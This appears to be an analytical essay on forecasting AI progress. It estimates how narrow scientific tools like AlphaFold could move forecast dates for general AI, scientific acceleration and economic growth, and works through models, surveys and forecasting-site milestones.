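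Whether a model predicts a "singularity" also depends on the form of its equations. In models like this one, growth that stays faster than exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that some feedback loops don't do this. If yearly progress is proportional to A × log(A), where A is the level of capability, growth accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. Since the two kinds of growth could look similar for years, the six-year figure is best treated as a sign of very rapid acceleration. Ord also points out that the model measures AI's efficiency, not its intelligence. Real progress could be faster than the model implies if AI also did research that made it more intelligent.

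### What a model of tools would need

A forecaster could begin with GATE, since its automation curve can take any shape. The simplest change would be to give each field its own curve. But computation alone would still decide when tools arrived, so the model would also need a rule for dating them:

- A tool for a task arrives when there is enough data, enough computation and enough money to build it, whichever comes last.
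- Machines take over the task when either a tool or a general AI can do it, whichever comes first.

Suppose chemists want a tool that predicts which catalysts will work. The computation is already available, someone will fund the tool in 2028, and the data will be ready in 2029, so the task could be automated in 2029. If general AI would otherwise take over the task in 2035, the tool brings automation forward by six years. Estimating these dates for every important task in chemistry would give the share of those tasks automated in each year. The 2035 date would need the same check, because general AI might also have to wait for the data.

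Six additions would be enough to represent the tool-driven route:

| Addition | Why the model needs it | What forecasters can measure now |
|---|---|---|
| Capability by field | AI can be excellent in one field and poor in another | scores in contests such as CASP, in fields that have them |
| Automation share by field | even a perfect tool may do only a small part of the work | researchers' time and laboratories' spending, if they record them by task |
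| Stock of data | some tools need examples that nobody has collected | the size, growth and cost of public archives |
| Cost and arrival rate of tools | someone has to pay for each tool | release dates and some training costs |
| Experimental capacity | people still have to test predictions | yearly numbers of clinical trials, protein structures and other results |
| Spillover table | progress in one field may speed up another | citations between fields, as a rough guide |

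The stock of data is probably the easiest to measure, at least for public archives. It is harder to know how much data a tool will need, and that amount may fall as methods improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that a shortage of good data could hold AI back, but also a study arguing that most algorithmic progress allows developers to get more from the same data. If that study is right, a tool model should lower the number of examples required with each passing year, or its forecasts for data-poor fields will be too late.

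The cost of a tool should include the difference between its value to society and the revenue it earns. GATE has an optional setting for this, which reduces investment in AI research because developers don't receive all the benefits. This underinvestment may be worse for scientific tools. AlphaFold's database is free, so its value to biologists gives a company little direct reason to build the next such tool. A tool for designing drugs is more likely to pay for itself. The rate at which new tools arrive therefore has to depend on public and charitable funding as well as on expected profits.

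Davidson's model already includes a version of experimental capacity. Some tasks in chip research require physical equipment, and he guesses that unlimited AGI without any extra equipment would speed up the research about 100-fold. Computing power for experiments similarly limits software research. Modellers could add similar limits for laboratories and clinical trials, but these would differ a lot between fields, and Davidson calls even his figure for chips a "wild guess".

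Spillovers between fields are the hardest to measure. If chemists cite twice as many AI papers, they are probably using more AI, but the citation count doesn't measure how much faster their research is going. Economists could estimate that by comparing similar areas of chemistry that adopted a tool at different times, though they would have to repeat this for many pairs of fields. The effects may also take decades to appear.

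Even AI research lacks good public data. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. These figures would be very useful for the computing row of a spillover table but would not help with chemistry or medicine.

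### The case against more detail

A model with more realistic parts can make worse forecasts if nobody knows what numbers to put in it. GATE's automation curve needs three numbers. Ten fields with their own curves would need 30, and the spillovers between them would add 90.

Small errors in these numbers could change the conclusion. Suppose each of the ten fields has a self-feedback of 0.5 and helps each of the other nine equally. If every cross-effect is 0.05, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.95 and growth slows, but at 0.06 it is 1.04 and growth accelerates. No one can measure spillovers to within 0.01, so a modeller could get either result with equally defensible assumptions.

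Existing models use far fewer numbers, and even those are hard to estimate. Davidson thinks the gap between 20% and 100% automation could be anywhere from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million. Extra detail also makes the calculations harder. GATE, for example, assumes that workers whose tasks AI takes over can either move freely to any other task or never move. *GATE* explains that anything in between would greatly complicate the planner's decisions.

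Leaving a number out of a model still means making an assumption about it, even when there are good reasons to keep the model small. Leaving out chemistry amounts to assuming that faster chemistry has no effect on AI or the economy. Using a single automation curve amounts to assuming that chemists' tasks will be automated at the same level of computation as equally difficult tasks in mathematics. A rough estimate would probably be more accurate than either assumption.

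A reasonable compromise would be to divide research into three groups: work done entirely on computers, experimental sciences with plentiful data, and experimental sciences with little data. This would need only six cross-effects instead of 90. Forecasters could then vary each one over a wide range and see which ones change the forecast date. The spillover from chemistry to computing would be worth measuring precisely only if it had a noticeable effect, and laboratories could start recording the share of experimental work if that mattered a lot.

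Forecasters could also test the model on the past by using only information available in 2020, such as the size of the Protein Data Bank and the cost of experiments, to estimate how much AlphaFold would speed up protein research. They could roughly check the result against Hill and Stein's estimate of a 16% to 25% relative increase. One success would prove little, since forecasters already know the answer and might adjust the model's settings to match it. They would also need to make predictions about several tools still under development, such as those OpenBind's data should make possible, and compare the results with those of a simpler model.

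## How far the forecast dates move

Forecasters can estimate how much narrow AI tools matter without modelling every science, as long as they distinguish three possibilities. The tools might transform science before a general AI researcher exists. They might help developers make better chips and algorithms, so that general AI arrives sooner. Or they might impress forecasters so much that they wrongly conclude general AI is near, which would change the forecasts but not when general AI arrives.

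### Tools that get there first

Suppose someone is forecasting a tenfold acceleration across science and thinks a general AI researcher would be enough to cause it. A forecast that considers only general AI leaves out the cases where tools cause the acceleration without it. The missing probability is

added probability = chance of no general AI researcher by the date × chance that tools suffice in that case

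| Chance of no general AI researcher by the date | Chance that tools suffice in that case | Added probability | Forecast changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 points | from 20% to 28% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | from 50% to 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 2 points | from 80% to 82% |
| 50% | 2% | 1 point | from 50% to 51% |
| 50% | 30% | 15 points | from 50% to 65% |

People who expect general AI soon have less reason to change their forecasts. Someone who gives it an 80% chance of arriving by a given date could raise their forecast for that date by at most 20 percentage points, even if narrow tools were certain to transform the pace of science by then.

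The chance that narrow tools alone transform the pace of science depends on why general AI hasn't arrived. If AI progress has stalled, the tools will probably disappoint too, because most of the best ones will be adapted general models. But if general models are excellent at everything except choosing problems and carrying projects through, or if governments have restricted them, the tools could be very good. For example, if AI progress has stalled in half of the cases without general AI, and tools have a 3% chance in that half and a 17% chance in the other, the overall chance is 10%.

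A deliberate slowdown is a realistic possibility. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models after a security incident, followed by restrictions on its Astra model. In the week after the restrictions began, work on other models used about 85% of the computing power that Astra lost. Those were OpenAI's own models, not scientific tools, but a long halt on general AI might free a lot of computing power for such tools.

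Forecasters also have to repeat the calculation for each date. If tools transformed science in 2034 and a general AI researcher arrived in 2037, a forecaster who ignored tools would have been too pessimistic about a transformation by 2035 but not about one by 2040.

How many years a forecast moves depends on how fast its probability rises over time. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and highly accurate forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do agree, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around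 2057, later than the usually quoted 2050.

If narrow tools had a 10% chance at every date of being enough without general AI, an acceleration by either route would reach even odds in about 2053, four years earlier than with general AI alone. For someone who thinks general AI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, rising by ten points a year, the same 10% would move the date by only about seven months. A 10% chance also seems too high for such an early date, given how long scientists take to collect data and adopt tools. At 2%, the date would move by just over a month.

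### Tools that bring general AI forward

If tools made AI progress 10% faster from now on, a general AI researcher otherwise ten years away would arrive about 11 months sooner, and one otherwise three years away would arrive about three months sooner.

One-off improvements move the forecast date much less. If algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year, bringing the date forward by a year would take a threefold gain on top of ordinary progress. At that rate, AlphaEvolve's saving in training Gemini would bring it forward by only about three days.

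Some forecasts already include AI's help to AI developers. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now bases much of its forecast on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that the uplift is now 2 times and that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. He thinks an uplift of 20 times would correspond to an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

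The uplift minus one must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The group published these numbers in August 2026, so the forecast date is May 2028. If the present uplift is only 1.2 times, the top of the range in a METR study that Kokotajlo cites, the same calculation gives May 2029. METR suspects its range is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study.

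Most of this uplift presumably comes from general language models, not from tools like AlphaChip. Forecasters who moved the model's result earlier to account for better coding tools would be counting those tools twice. They could reasonably move it earlier for faster chip design, which the model leaves out. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, thinks modelling data properly would push the dates slightly later, since the model assumes data improves in step with algorithms.

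### Tools that mislead forecasters

Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and then a spectacular scientific tool appears. If the chance of seeing such a tool was 90% if general AI is coming by 2035 and 80% if it isn't, the forecast should rise only to 43%. A forecaster who mistakenly puts the second figure at 30% will raise the forecast to 67%. That mistake adds 24 points, more than tools add in any row of the table above.

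AlphaFold, for example, should move forecasts of general AI only slightly, because so much good data was available that it could have appeared whether or not general AI was close. AlphaEvolve is better evidence about general AI, because its success depends partly on Gemini's ability to write programs.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a scenario in which AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with clear answers but has not transformed the economy by 2035, because these problems are only part of people's work. In the essay's fast scenario, the same training methods also succeed on tasks without clear answers, such as planning a marketing campaign from a company's scattered records. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to success on these messy tasks than to another record on tasks a computer can score.

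The essay describes the acceleration of AI research as the most important sign, but one that outsiders probably couldn't see. OpenAI has since published some data showing that, by mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. This is far more than the essay's slow scenario would suggest. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output.

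In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level mathematics questions but struggled to count objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues call such uneven abilities "jagged". They considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically, and one more excellent tool does little to narrow that range.

### What current forecasts count

The LEAP panel's milestone is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Tools that transformed biology would not count unless they could also do the work of lawyers, accountants and managers. The definition in a footnote instead requires AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of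 non-physical tasks, so panelists may have had different standards in mind.

A general AI researcher could exist well before this milestone, because a scientist doesn't need to be good at law or sales. Using the panel's dates therefore overstates how much room tools have to move the forecast. The panel may also be too cautious about AI progress. In April and May 2026, its median expert expected that the best AI at the end of the year would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR already reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May.

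Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two widely quoted questions. The easier one, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires "a single unified software system". It must pass a Turing test, do well on a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The rules exclude a system "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems", so a collection of scientific tools could not qualify even if it passed every test. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 as the date.

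The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). It also requires a single unified system, and its tests include a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose the machine, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, another forecasting site. The median forecast was June 2033 in late October 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 (according to a copy saved by the Longterm Wiki), and October 2032 by July. If a general AI researcher also has an even chance of existing by October 2032, a 10% chance that tools alone transform science by then would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a transformation. But the tests mainly measure conversation and general ability, so a system might pass them and still be a poor scientist.

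The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder is a narrower milestone than a general AI researcher. Faster progress in chemistry from AI tools would not count towards it, nor would better chip layouts. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

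The group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which would at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its abilities would include those of a general AI researcher, so it is the better milestone to use in the calculation. All of these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention, so they leave less time for tools to transform science first than a prediction of what will actually happen would. The AI Futures Project (2026) has since published an update dated 10 November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", so its August dates may be later than its current ones.

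OpenAI has given a target date rather than a probability. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes the original aim as a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI's September 2026 description is of a system that can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment". The target covers only AI research, so meeting it would not show that AI could do a biologist's job, and speeding up biology with narrow tools would not meet it.

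OpenAI says it has reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, much as they would with narrow tools. But the intern runs on general models, so its success is not evidence that narrow tools alone are enough to transform the pace of science.

### Four milestones

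A tenfold acceleration in chemistry or medicine would not count as reaching any of these milestones. The next table compares four milestones for 2040, assuming a 50% chance that no general AI researcher exists by then. The chances for tools are rough guesses based on the bottlenecks, data and spillovers described earlier.

| Milestone | Would a tool-driven speed-up count? | Chance that tools suffice without general AI | Added probability | Main obstacle for tools |
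|---|---|---|---|---|
| General AI researcher | no | none, by definition | none | people still choose problems and judge results |
| Tenfold speed-up in at least one field | yes | 30% | 15 points | tools must cover at least two thirds of the field's research spending |
| Tenfold speed-up across science | yes | 3% | 1.5 points | many fields lack data or depend on slow experiments |
| Explosive GDP growth | yes | 0.5% | 0.25 points | most of the ordinary economy must speed up too |

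Readers who think 30% is far too high or too low for one field can substitute another number. The ranking of the last three milestones is much more certain than the numbers, because each milestone requires nearly everything the previous one does, and more. The best candidates for the one-field milestone are fields where researchers do almost all their work on computers, although some of those may also be among the first fields that general AI can take over.

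For GDP, the assumption that a general AI researcher would be enough also becomes doubtful. The more complete formula is

chance of the milestone = (chance of general AI × chance that it suffices by the date) + (chance of no general AI × chance that tools suffice)

If general AI had a 20% chance of causing explosive growth by 2040, the two terms would be 10% and 0.25%. Uncertainty about general AI's effect on the economy would then matter far more than uncertainty about narrow AI tools.

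A tenfold acceleration would mean growth of about 20% a year, and even that may be too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Economists are more cautious. The institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.5% for the United States in a similar scenario, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%.

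The same economists gave a 47% chance to a more moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories. Yet they expected growth to stay close to its historical trend, because new technology spreads slowly and human labour remains a bottleneck in many industries. Many of them evidently think AI could change how scientists work without transforming the economy.

### Missed transformations and misplaced credit

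Anyone tracking transformative AI through the LEAP panel's AGI question could miss a tenfold speed-up in medical research. This is a serious fault in milestones based on what AI can do, and moving their dates a few years earlier doesn't fix it.

Milestones based on effects avoid this problem, but it is hard to decide what to credit for an effect. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. For 2040, the median expert answered 25% and the median superforecaster 45%. Forecasters with high estimates mostly took "AI-discovered" broadly, while some with low estimates doubted that narrow tools would count. One forecaster asked whether random forests, an older statistical method, were AI. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different definitions of "AI-discovered" rather than different expectations about drugs.

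The same problem arose in mathematics, where panelists had to estimate the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions. Some counted any meaningful help to human mathematicians, but another pointed out that the rules required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Even under this stricter rule, a specialised proof checker and a general language model could both be necessary, so neither would deserve all the credit.

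More careful definitions help only partly. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to define a "3X acceleration of progress" in AI by how fast effective compute grows. Tools that made chemistry ten times as fast would not meet this definition unless they also tripled the growth of effective compute. Some participants still seem to have interpreted the term differently.

A forecaster could ask when a named field will speed up tenfold and, separately, whether a general AI researcher will exist when the speed-up begins. The answers would show whether people expect the acceleration before general AI, but not whether they expect narrow tools or general language models to cause it. To distinguish those causes, forecasters would also have to state whether they count a language model that runs specialised tools as a narrow tool. If counting such hybrids raised the chance for one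 field from 30% to 60%, the definition alone would double the added probability from 15 points to 30.
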